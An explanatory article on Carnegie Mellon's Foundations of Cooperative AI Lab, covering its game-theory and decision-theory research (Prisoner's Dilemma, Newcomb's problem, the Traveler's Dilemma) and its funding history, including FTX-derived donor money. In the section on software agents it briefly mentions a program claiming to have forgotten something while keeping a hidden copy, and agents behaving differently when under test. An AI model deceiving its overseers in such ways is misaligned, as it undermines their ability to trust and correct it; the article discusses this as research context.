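# The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon and its work on decision theory for AI safety

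## What the lab studies and the game theory it starts from

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) is a research group in Carnegie Mellon University's Computer Science Department. Its director, Vincent Conitzer, is a computer scientist with courtesy appointments in philosophy and the business school. Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at the university, is the assistant director, according to an undated biography at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation where he used to work. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer says the lab's goal is to rebuild game theory from the ground up so that it suits "advanced, autonomous AI agents", and above all to find out how such agents can cooperate. Two funders gave $3.5 million to start the lab, according to the university's February 2022 announcement, *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This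 Fall*.

That goal comes from a worry that AI systems will interact with one another with little chance for a person to step in. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets out the lab's agenda and places it within AI safety, the research area that tries to prevent harmful unintended behaviour in advanced AI systems. Much of AI safety deals with alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims people want it to. Researchers in cooperative AI start from several systems whose goals partly conflict, each perhaps serving a different person or company, and look for ways the systems can reach outcomes that are good for all parties. *What is Cooperative AI?*, a course page from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field, defines it more broadly to include using AI to help people cooperate with each other. The forum essay *Cooperative AI three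 things that confused me as a beginner* reports that the field's boundaries are not yet settled. Cooperation between AI systems can also be unwelcome, for example to customers when competing shops' pricing algorithms collude.

Longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, is part of the lab's history mainly through the lab's funders, and the lab's theorems do not depend on it.

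Conitzer and Oesterheld work mostly with *noncooperative* game theory, in which each player chooses an action separately and no mechanism exists at the outset to enforce agreements. The name "cooperative AI" can suggest cooperative game theory, an older branch of mathematics that studies which coalitions form and what they do, assuming that some mechanism enforces whatever their members agree on. The noncooperative approach suits the researchers' aims because much of the problem they study would be gone if a court or a contract already held AI agents to their agreements.

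### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Nash equilibrium

A description of a game lists the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in any situation that can arise in the game. If everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is just an action or a lottery over actions, called a mixed strategy. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player values an outcome overall, including any concern for the other players' welfare.

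The game that recurs throughout the lab's work is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld use these payoffs, with Player 1's number first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, so Player 1 does not need to guess what Player 2 will do. A strategy that does better than every alternative, whatever the other players do, is called strictly dominant. Player 2 is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

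A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. If both players are defecting, one who switches alone to cooperating lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting alone. Most games have no dominant strategies, and in those games the Nash equilibrium is the usual tool for working out what self-interested players might do.

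The prisoner's dilemma can arise without anybody being selfish in the ordinary sense. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, whichever fund pays for it. Fund 1 also values clean streets in Town 1 at 3 units per dollar, and Fund 2 values clean streets in Town 2 at the same rate. Neither cares about the other's town. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units of what it values. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. Every dollar a fund moves from the climate to its own town gains it one unit and takes two from the other fund, so both spend all their money on their own towns.

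Game theorists' standard explanation for why people cooperate more often than this analysis suggests is that people meet again. Suppose the same two players repeat the game forever, and a payoff in the next round counts for only a fraction γ of the same payoff now. Each player adopts the "grim trigger" strategy, which is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. Sticking to this strategy is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − γ) in total. Defecting is worth 4 once and then 1 in every later round, or 4 + γ/(1 − γ) in total. With the payoffs in the table, sticking to the strategy is at least as good whenever γ is one third or more, so even fairly impatient players can keep cooperating.

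Conitzer and Oesterheld do not think that repeating a game is enough to secure cooperation. They point out that some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. They also cite a 2015 model by Moon and Conitzer in which players hear about defections from their neighbours in a social network. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from everyone to no one. Repeated games also have a vast number of equilibria, good and bad. Two players who aim for slightly different good equilibria may reach an outcome that is neither good nor an equilibrium.

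Finding the best equilibrium of a game, so that everybody can be told to play it, is NP-hard even for one-shot games with two players. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves any NP-hard problem quickly in all large cases. Finding just any equilibrium is easier, which is part of the reason, according to Conitzer and Oesterheld, why AI researchers have mostly settled for that. Several of the lab's own results are hardness results of this kind. They concern the worst cases, so many particular games may still be easy.

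### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The argument for defecting was that it leaves a player better off whatever the other player does. Arguments of this kind can go badly wrong, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. He should instead weigh each outcome by its probability *if* he studies, do the same for not studying, and compare the results. Philosophers disagree about how to read that "if", and the disagreement matters when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

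The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is reliable.

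| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says that one should choose the act which, taken as evidence, makes good outcomes most likely. The value of an act A is the sum over states S of P(S | A) × u(A, S), where P(S | A) is the probability of the state given that one does A, and u is the payoff. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who takes one box has a 0.99 probability of getting the million, for an expected $990,000. An agent who takes both boxes can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. With these payoffs, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than chance.

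Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. In a version due to the philosopher David Lewis, the value of an act A is the sum over K of P(K) × u(A, K), where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act. The probability of K does not change with the act being considered. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the million is in the box and that it is not. If q is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the value of q, so a follower of CDT takes both.

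The most common objection to CDT is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to turn down money, which is irrational, and that anyone facing the boxes would still get more by taking both. Some hold this view even if the predictor cannot be wrong. Their own favourite examples are medical. Suppose that one underlying condition causes both a disease and a liking for some pleasant habit, but the habit itself is harmless. The evidential calculation seems to favour giving up the habit, because doing so would be a sign of better health, even though it would not improve one's health. The encyclopedia entry supports the causal side, but the question remains open, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still discusses Newcomb's problem.

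The disagreement between EDT and CDT also affects the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a player's opponent thinks exactly as she does, her choice is strong evidence about the opponent's choice but has no effect on it, just as with the content of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. EDT then favours cooperating, while CDT favours defecting. Conitzer (2019) points out in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that most economists and game theorists follow CDT, often without knowing it. The textbook conclusion that players should defect therefore already assumes an answer to the disputed question of which theory is right.

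A causal decision theorist can agree with one-boxers that it is rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer *before* the predictor looks, because that disposition causes the million to be there. This would be a strange project for a person, but it is ordinary work for a programmer. Conitzer notes that under any of these theories, whoever writes an agent's algorithm has a strong power of commitment and may as well use it. This still leaves open how the agent itself should reason in a situation its designer did not foresee.

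Conitzer has published an argument against EDT, though he grants that its analysis seems to get something right about identical programs. He is more critical of functional decision theory, a newer proposal. Under this theory, an agent takes account of the logical link between its own decision and that of anyone running the same algorithm, and generally acts as it would have committed to act beforehand. He imagines a perfect predictor that pays an agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would otherwise do something disastrous to everyone, equivalent to losing $1,000. On his reading, the theory has the agent carry out the disaster even if the agent first learns of the game after the predictor has decided not to pay. He calls this unacceptable and would rather build up from restricted theories in specific settings, where the problems are well defined and an efficient algorithm would be useful.

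### How software agents differ from people

Newcomb's predictor and the perfect psychological twin are much less far-fetched for software than for people, because whoever controls a program can do things to it that nobody can do to a person. Conitzer thinks AI researchers often miss this because they model artificial agents on themselves. Four of these possibilities recur throughout the lab's work.

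Programs can be copied, so two self-driving cars of the same make may meet on the road running the same code, each acting for its own owner. The programmers who write that code then face Nozick's question of whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence.

An AI program's opponent may be able to read its source code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that defection is dominant in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if players cannot inspect each other, but that programs that read each other's source code before acting can cooperate. This brings back the problem of how to predict someone who is trying to predict you at the same time.

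An opponent or a regulator can also run the program in a simulation and watch what it does. Philosophers have long debated whether we could tell if we were living in a simulation, and the question has practical importance for an agent that may be under test.

The owner of an AI agent can also erase its memory. Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they once knew in the game. Economists had little reason to go beyond this assumption, because making human subjects forget on command is generally impossible or wrong. But the designer of a software agent decides what it remembers, and so has to consider what it should believe when it can't tell the present occasion from an earlier one. Philosophers know this question from the Sleeping Beauty problem.

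None of these features is guaranteed. A program can claim to have forgotten something but keep a hidden copy. As a remedy, *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes secure hardware, where the agent runs in a sealed part of a processor that lets outsiders verify which program is inside. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also lists code-reading and imperfect memory as distinctive features of AI agents, along with preferences that change during a game, for instance because a human tries to reprogram the agent.

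Game theorists normally take the list of players as given, but in AI systems that list is also something to design. A fleet of cars that pools its data and updates its software together could count as one agent or as thousands. Conitzer suggests that it may be best to think of a system as several agents when two of its parts share no information, or when one part loses its memory before serving a new user.

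## How the lab was founded and who paid for it

In early May 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a nonprofit in Basel, Switzerland, committed $15 million to the new Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). Allan Dafoe and colleagues announced the foundation on 4 May in a commentary in *Nature*. On a 2021 web page, CAIF described itself as "forthcoming" and listed only a "prospective" board.

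In September 2021 CERR committed another $3 million, this time to Carnegie Mellon University, to help establish Conitzer's lab. The month comes from *Polaris Ventures*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. CAIF added $500,000, its first major grant. In its *Announcements*, CAIF mentioned both gifts and invited applications for a postdoctoral post at the lab while Conitzer was still at Duke and Oxford. Carnegie Mellon announced the gifts in February 2022 and said Conitzer would arrive from Duke that fall.

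Conitzer was returning to Carnegie Mellon, where he had finished his doctorate in 2006 under the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, who was still on the faculty. In 2011 Duke promoted him from assistant professor straight to full professor, which made him the youngest full professor there. By 2022 he was Duke's professor of computer science, economics and philosophy. With that record he hardly needed outside money to get a job, and the gifts went to his work with the new lab.

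Sources differ on when the lab began because they count from different events. The funding dates from 2021, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants dates its own contribution to 2021–2025. The university's announcement and Conitzer's arrival were both in 2022. Carnegie Mellon University's *Post Doctoral Fellow* (2024), a job advertisement that opened in November 2023, still refers to "a new lab being set up", perhaps because somebody reused older text.

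### One donor behind both gifts

CERR gave $3 million of the lab's $3.5 million directly. The other $500,000 came from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which CERR had endowed with $15 million. CAIF still lists that $15 million as its backing on its current website and mentions no other large donor, so nearly all of the lab's founding money probably came from CERR originally.

CAIF itself chose the lab, but one of the five prospective members of CAIF's board, Ruairi Donnelly, had co-founded its donor, CERR. Another, Dario Amodei, heads the AI company Anthropic, and CERR invested in Anthropic's Series A and Series B funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. The other three were Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Donors commonly sit on the boards of charities they have endowed, but the overlap makes CAIF's grant weak evidence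 of a second, independent judgement that the lab deserved support.

Donnelly and Amodei are no longer CAIF trustees. The current trustees include Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer for the same donor, and CAIF lists Conitzer as an adviser.

The donor has changed its name twice, so pages from different years can appear to describe three organisations. CERR became Polaris Ventures in July 2022. By March 2025 it was called Macroscopic Ventures, the name used in the EA Forum's entry *Cooperative AI Foundation*, which was last edited that month. CAIF now credits its founding $15 million to Macroscopic, although the donor was called CERR in 2021.

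CERR said it supported CAIF because it wanted to improve "the quality of life of future generations", which is in effect a longtermist aim. When Carnegie Mellon announced the gifts, CERR added that AI would play a growing part in society over the coming decades and that AI systems should therefore have cooperative intelligence. Under the name Polaris Ventures, it made grants in decision theory and game theory, the lab's two main subjects, as well as in population ethics and in peace and conflict studies. Now called Macroscopic, it has a more specific interest in AI. It hopes that cooperative AI can reduce existential risks from conflict, meaning the risk that a conflict ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. It also works on the welfare of AI systems and on preventing malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI.

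The donor also has close ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity whose staff study how advanced AI could lead to the worst possible futures, especially those with suffering on an enormous scale. Conflict between powerful AI systems could lead to such a future, which helps explain why people with this concern are interested in bargaining and game theory. According to CLR's *Team* page, Jonas Vollmer co-founded CLR in 2013 and later co-founded and co-led Macroscopic. Clifton is a trustee of both CLR and CAIF. CAIF's research director, Lewis Hammond, was a CLR summer fellow in 2021. CLR has also received grants from the donor. In 2021 the donor, CLR and the newly founded CAIF drew on the same small circle of people, and so did the lab when it hired. These ties were not secret, and a small field will always have some people in several roles.

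### The FTX tokens

Much of CERR's wealth came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the connection in February 2023, and the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises its account.

Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm with close ties to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019. FTX was introducing its own digital token, FTT, and let early employees buy it at 5 cents. Public trading opened a few weeks later at $1. According to his lawyer, Donnelly asked to exchange $562,000 of his salary for FTT, or about 11.2 million tokens at the employee price. At his request, FTX sent them as a grant to the Swiss charity he had co-founded. The charity made millions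 of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly was still at FTX.

At the opening price the tokens were worth about $11.2 million, twenty times the salary he gave up for them. That is less than the $18 million CERR committed to CAIF and Carnegie Mellon in 2021, so the charity must have had other money, presumably because it sold some tokens at higher prices or its investments did well. The EA Forum's entry gives its assets as around $200 million in July 2022. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*, which also draws on the *Journal*, gives about $150 million for early 2023. The article describes this figure as the profit from the tokens in one passage and as the charity's total assets in another. The second reading fits better, since the article also gives the roughly $30 million then frozen on FTX as a fifth of the charity's wealth.

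Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, replied that his client had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. In a note from his law firm, Mintz, titled *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, Halperin describes the tokens as unpaid wages and insists that they "were not FTX's funds". His reply addresses who owned the tokens but not why they became so valuable, which depended on the market's confidence in an exchange that later failed.

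CERR made its commitment to Carnegie Mellon fourteen months before FTX went bankrupt. These accounts contain no allegations of wrongdoing by the university or the lab, and they do not trace particular dollars from token sales to the lab. But the donor could afford such gifts largely because of FTX.

The outcome of the charity's claim in the bankruptcy is unclear. In February 2023 Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the frozen account for a fraction of its face value. A sale would have given Polaris some cash immediately and left the buyer to wait for the court.

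Another danger was that the bankruptcy estate would try to take back money that had already left FTX. In December 2022 the people running FTX in bankruptcy said they would arrange for charities to return its donations and would sue any that refused. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the EA Forum, says the estate had two years to bring such suits and apparently did not try to extend the period. It concludes that recipients should now be safe unless the estate has already sued them or they have signed an agreement to pause the time limit. The post is a general reading of the law, which it warns is not legal advice, and it does not settle whether Polaris could recover its own $30 million.

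A more recent case is closer to Halperin's argument about wages. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reports on Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former FTX employee who wanted $650,000 of his bonus pay to go to a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. In January 2026 a Delaware bankruptcy court ruled in his favour, and the trust that recovers money for FTX's creditors gave notice of appeal. An important difference is that Rheingans-Yoo was still asking the estate to pay him, whereas Donnelly's charity had its tokens in 2019. The ruling still gives some support to the general idea that an employee's pay remains his to give away.

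### Who joined the lab

Oesterheld, the assistant director, worked at CLR from 2016 to 2018 and still advises it and mentors its summer fellows. His Future of Life Institute biography, *Caspar Oesterheld*, describes most of his work as learning and game theory aimed at safe future interactions between AI agents with conflicting objectives.

Emery Cooper was also at CLR, as a summer research fellow in 2020. She has a degree in mathematics and statistics from Cambridge and studied biostatistics at a unit of Britain's Medical Research Council, according to a copy of CLR's fund page in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a directory of grants.

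Emanuel Tewolde earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at the Technical University of Darmstadt and a master's at Imperial College London, and worked on machine learning for renewable energy systems at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. He then became Conitzer's doctoral student. His stated interests are algorithmic game theory, which studies how to compute the solutions of games, and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error.

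The postdoctoral advertisement described Conitzer's ideal candidate as someone who knew game theory, AI and multiagent systems, and formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that uses probability and logic to study what it is rational to believe. Candidates did not need a background in all of these, and a doctorate in philosophy, economics or mathematics would do as well as one in computer science. This was unusual for a computer science department, and including epistemology makes sense only if the lab takes seriously the question of what an agent should believe about its own situation. The advertisement did not mention existential risk, effective altruism or longtermism, and applicants had to submit publications and letters of recommendation, as for any other academic post.

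All three appear to have stayed. CLR's staff page, which already includes its summer fellows for 2026, still lists Oesterheld as a doctoral student and the lab's assistant director. The fund page that places Cooper at the lab mentions a 2025 change of leadership at CLR, so it dates from that year or later.

Less is public about who pays for the lab now. The grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) was to run until 2025. Some of CAIF's money still reaches the group, because *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists Tewolde, and the fellowship comes with financial support. In July 2025 CAIF said that it had made four further grants that year but had not yet published them, so a renewal is possible. The original donor, Macroscopic Ventures, has since grown. It gave away around $30 million in 2025 and now describes itself as a team of 14 that puts up to $100 million a year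 into grants and investments. It could easily afford to keep supporting a small theory group, but it is unclear whether it has.

### Whether the money steers the research

Critics of AI safety have asked whether donors with a particular picture of the future are changing what academics study. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They find that this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They also discuss FTX's grant-making fund, which paid for many of the community's projects in 2022, and note that academic research groups have begun to attract sizable donations. In their view,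 evaluating the community's claims about AI requires understanding the moral convictions that accompany them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* takes up their account and credits this culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking.

FOCAL fits this description in several respects. A donor with longtermist aims provided its founding money, and two of its researchers came through a charity that the same donor has funded. People on internet forums had long discussed several of its research questions before anyone at Carnegie Mellon worked on them. Conitzer has also presented the lab as part of this effort, citing it in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer* as an example of his research relevant to "AI existential safety".

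Nothing in the public terms suggests that the donors can decide what the lab finds. CAIF says its grant is for establishing the lab, laying the foundations of a decision and game theory that would help advanced machines cooperate, and understanding how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". The grant also covers workshops, online seminars and visitors. CAIF mentions no right to approve topics, staff or papers. Carnegie Mellon calls both payments gifts, and at American universities a gift usually comes with fewer conditions than a research contract. Much of the lab's output also consists of theorems, and anyone can check a proof regardless of who paid for it. But checking a proof doesn't establish whether its assumptions were the right ones to start from, or whether the problem deserved so much attention.

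Donors have much more influence over the choice of questions, and CAIF is open about wanting it. One of its tests for a possible grant is "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" It is less inclined to fund work that is, so a successful grant by this standard gets academics to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. CAIF also wants "differential progress", which means advancing skills that help everyone faster than skills that are just as useful for harm. An AI system that understands other agents well may cooperate better with them, but it may also be better at deceiving them. A system that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat.

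CAIF has funded more than the kind of theory that Conitzer does. By December 2024 it had listed twelve grants, including ones for a machine learning contest with 672 submissions, a Cornell study of how to define an agent's intentions, and a Stanford project on how people judge whether someone helped or hindered someone else. The Stanford grant and FOCAL's were the two largest, at $500,000 each. All twelve projects fall under cooperative AI, but their range suggests that CAIF was not trying to spread one school of decision theory.

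Public agencies and other foundations also choose which questions to fund. In FOCAL's case, Conitzer's earlier record suggests that the money paid for work he was already inclined to do rather than changing his direction. He published a model of cooperation in social networks with Moon in 2015. His 2019 paper on designing an agent's preferences, beliefs and identity came two years before the gifts and already contained much of the lab's programme. The $3.5 million therefore cannot have been the source of these interests. He may, however, have partly acquired them from the same community, whose members had been writing about copied agents and predictors for years.

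Conitzer does not fit neatly into the picture of AI safety as a closed community, because he also works on AI ethics. Ahmed and colleagues describe AI ethics researchers as concentrating on harms that AI systems already do, and note that people often portray them and AI safety researchers as opponents. When Carnegie Mellon announced Conitzer's move, it mentioned his interest in systems more intelligent than humans and in fairness, bias and autonomous weapons. He held that an algorithm used to set bail ought to be interpretable, but that one used to predict whether a tumour is malignant need not be. He also leads technical AI engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Nor has he simply adopted the AI safety community's favourite ideas, since he objects to functional decision theory, which came out of that community.

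The donors may have had more effect on younger researchers than on Conitzer, who would have been a professor somewhere anyway. A doctoral student or postdoc can spend years on the foundations of decision theory only if somebody pays for it. Oesterheld had worked on related questions at CLR before the lab existed, so the money did not create his interest, but it may well have made it easier for people like him to pursue such questions in a leading computer science department. That would be a real influence on academic research, and it is roughly what the donors said they wanted.

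Whether this is good depends partly on what one thinks the alternative was. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* criticises AI safety researchers for building their own intellectual world outside the universities, and suggests that they lost some of academia's strengths as a result. A lab at Carnegie Mellon is a partial remedy, because its members have to convince referees and colleagues who don't depend on the donors. Ahmed and colleagues could cite the same lab as an example of the community's members spreading into academia and gaining influence there. Both descriptions can be true, because referees are good at finding mistakes in proofs but rarely ask whether a whole line of research gets too much money.

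CAIF published a description of its grant, which made up only one seventh of the founding money. The public statements about CERR's $3 million give its purpose but no conditions, so any claim that the lab had much or little freedom is based mostly on the smaller grant.

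## The argument that aligning each AI system is not enough

A donor might fairly ask why anyone needs a new game theory for AI agents. If engineers align each system closely enough with what people want, the systems should have little to fight over. Conitzer and Oesterheld take up this objection at the start of their 2023 agenda. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. AI systems will control more of the world, so they will interact more often and with more at stake.
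2. These systems will pursue objectives that differ at least slightly, for instance because they act for different people.
3. Even if each system's objective is very close to what people want, the systems may reach a terrible outcome together.
4. Advanced AI agents differ from the players whom game theorists usually study, so researchers must extend game theory before they can analyse such agents or help them cooperate.

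As evidence that interactions between programs can go badly, they cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% very quickly and high-frequency traders played a major part. This was one episode in one market, so extending the concern to self-driving cars, power grids and weapons is a forecast, though not an outlandish one.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that well-aligned systems can still produce bad outcomes when they interact. If that were false, engineers could make AI safe one system at a time, without game theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld support the claim with a single worked example, which proves that such outcomes are possible but doesn't show how often they will occur.

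### The Traveler's Dilemma

The example is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, a game from a 1994 article by the economist Kaushik Basu. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses the quality of its own part, a whole number from 0 to 7. The overall quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers. People want that quality to be high, but they are not players. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, 2 if the numbers are equal, or 0 if it chose the higher number.

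If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops alone to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10 and leaves the other with 6. The same temptation exists at every level above 0:

| Both agents choose | Each gets | An agent that drops one level alone gets |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | (no lower level) |

An agent that drops one level loses one point of quality, but its bonus rises from 2 to 4, so it gains one point overall. At level 0, neither agent can go lower, and one that goes higher alone cuts its payoff from 2 to 0. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose 0. Each agent then gets 2 when it could have had 9, and the public gets the worst possible service.

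Whatever an agent believes about the other's choice, 7 is never its best choice. If the other might choose 6 or 7, choosing 6 is better than choosing 7. If the other will certainly choose 5 or less, the highest number it might choose is better than 7. Once both agents have ruled out 7, the same reasoning rules out 6, then 5, and so on down to 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also converge on 0 if they consider only the learner's own payoff.

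A bonus of 4 on a scale from 0 to 7 may not look like near-perfect alignment, but they point out that adding more quality levels brings the alignment as close to perfect as one likes. An agent gains by undercutting whenever the bonus exceeds two steps on the scale, so a bonus of 4 does the same damage if quality runs from 0 to 7,000, where the bonus is trivial compared with the stakes. But the agents then have 7,000 steps to descend instead of seven. An agent that reasons all the way down has to trust that the other will reason just as far, and two slow learners could provide good service for a long time before reaching the bottom. In this example, closer alignment requires a longer chain of undercutting, which makes the result somewhat less alarming than it first looks.

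Better alignment also helps if the scale stays the same. If qualities are whole numbers and the bonus is below 2, an agent no longer gains by undercutting the other, and both choosing 7 becomes an equilibrium. But this good outcome isn't guaranteed, because both choosing 0 is still an equilibrium, as is every other matching pair. An agent that raises its quality alone loses its half of the bonus without improving the service.

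### Why designers might leave the conflict in

Somebody who controlled both agents could delete the bonus. In his 2019 paper on designing preferences, beliefs and identities, Conitzer treats an agent's objective as a choice of this kind, whereas economists usually take preferences as given. He also explains why designers might not remove the conflict, citing an argument by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that people would be unlikely to buy a self-driving car that did not put its occupants first. If self-driving cars are safer, selling "selfish" ones could save more lives overall, because more people would use them. The conflict between two such cars would reflect what their owners wanted. Conitzer and Oesterheld allow for this case with a second reading of their game, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with a different part of humanity and the two parts want slightly different things.

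Besides conflict between agents, the 2019 paper covers how to decide what an AI system should value when many people have a say. Conitzer suggests asking them for trade-offs, since people find it hard to put an absolute number on saving a patient. One person might consider saving 100 patients of one type as valuable as saving 103 of another. If one unit of A is worth x units of B, and one unit of B is worth y units of C, a consistent person should value one unit of A at x × y units of C. Real answers will often be inconsistent and differ between people, so the designer needs a rule for combining them.

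Designers can also choose where one agent ends and another begins, and they can draw that boundary differently for different purposes. For example, cars could make selfish decisions on the road but share all their data, or drive altruistically but keep their owners' locations private. Conitzer also points out that people still disagree about what an agent that forgets should believe, even if it knows the exact probabilities of chance events in its world.

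### Three lines of research that meet in the agenda

In a later set of slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer calls the 2019 paper an "early blue sky paper" and directs his audience to the new lab. By then he was bringing together questions from three fields.

Game theorists have long asked which equilibrium players will reach when a game has several, a problem they call equilibrium selection. AI researchers could mostly ignore it because their popular benchmarks were two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and any equilibrium strategy in such a game is as good as any other. Economists who only want to predict behaviour can list all of a game's equilibria, but people who build AI agents have to get them to one good equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld regard this as an understudied problem that arises throughout their agenda.

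Philosophers of decision theory are interested in strange agents, such as ones that face a predictor or a copy of themselves. Conitzer imagines two self-driving cars that run the same code and face a Prisoner's Dilemma between aggressive and defensive driving. He writes that one may feel each car should drive defensively, even for selfish reasons.

People in AI safety were worried about conflict between powerful systems. On this subject, the agenda cites two works from 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* by Dafoe and others, and Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which the Effective Altruism Foundation published. Conitzer had kept some distance from this community. In 2019 he described its ideas about superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) as "intriguing thought experiments" and said that most of its proposals were too general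 to evaluate. The agenda addresses the same worry but replaces the community's methods with small games in which one can prove results.

### Playing the game again

In theory, agents can easily sustain cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose both agents choose 7 as long as nobody has ever chosen anything else, and choose 0 forever after any departure. Following this plan is worth 9/(1 − γ), where γ is again the weight of the next round relative to the current one. Undercutting once and then being punished is worth 10 + 2γ/(1 − γ). The agents can therefore stay at 7 whenever γ is at least one eighth, so even very impatient agents can cooperate.

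But the same threat also supports worse arrangements. By the folk theorems, patient players can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs in which each gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game each agent can always secure 2 by choosing 0, so every quality level qualifies. For example, both agents can stay at 3 forever if γ is at least one quarter. Once γ reaches one half, all eight levels are equilibria.

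Two agents that each play a sensible strategy can still get a bad outcome. Suppose one programmer writes an agent that plays 7 and punishes anything else, and another writes one that plays 5 and punishes anything else. In the first round they get 5 and 9. In every later round both choose 0 and get 2 each. Neither programmer could have found the problem by testing their own program against a copy of itself. For two players, though, computers can find an equilibrium more easily in repeated games than in one-shot games, because the folk theorem shows that repeated games have so many equilibria. This becomes more complicated with three or more players.

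Repetition also works less well when players are slow to learn of a defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the lab's agenda, γ has to be at least one third if punishment follows in the next round. If a defector can collect 4 points a round for five rounds before anyone reacts, γ has to be about 0.8. *Maximal Cooperation in Repeated Games on Social Networks*, by Moon and Conitzer, studies such delays. It proves that every network has a single largest group whose members can cooperate forever, and gives an efficient way to compute it. In the paper's experiments this group collapsed suddenly, probably because a player who stops cooperating can no longer threaten to withdraw cooperation, which gives their neighbours less reason to continue.

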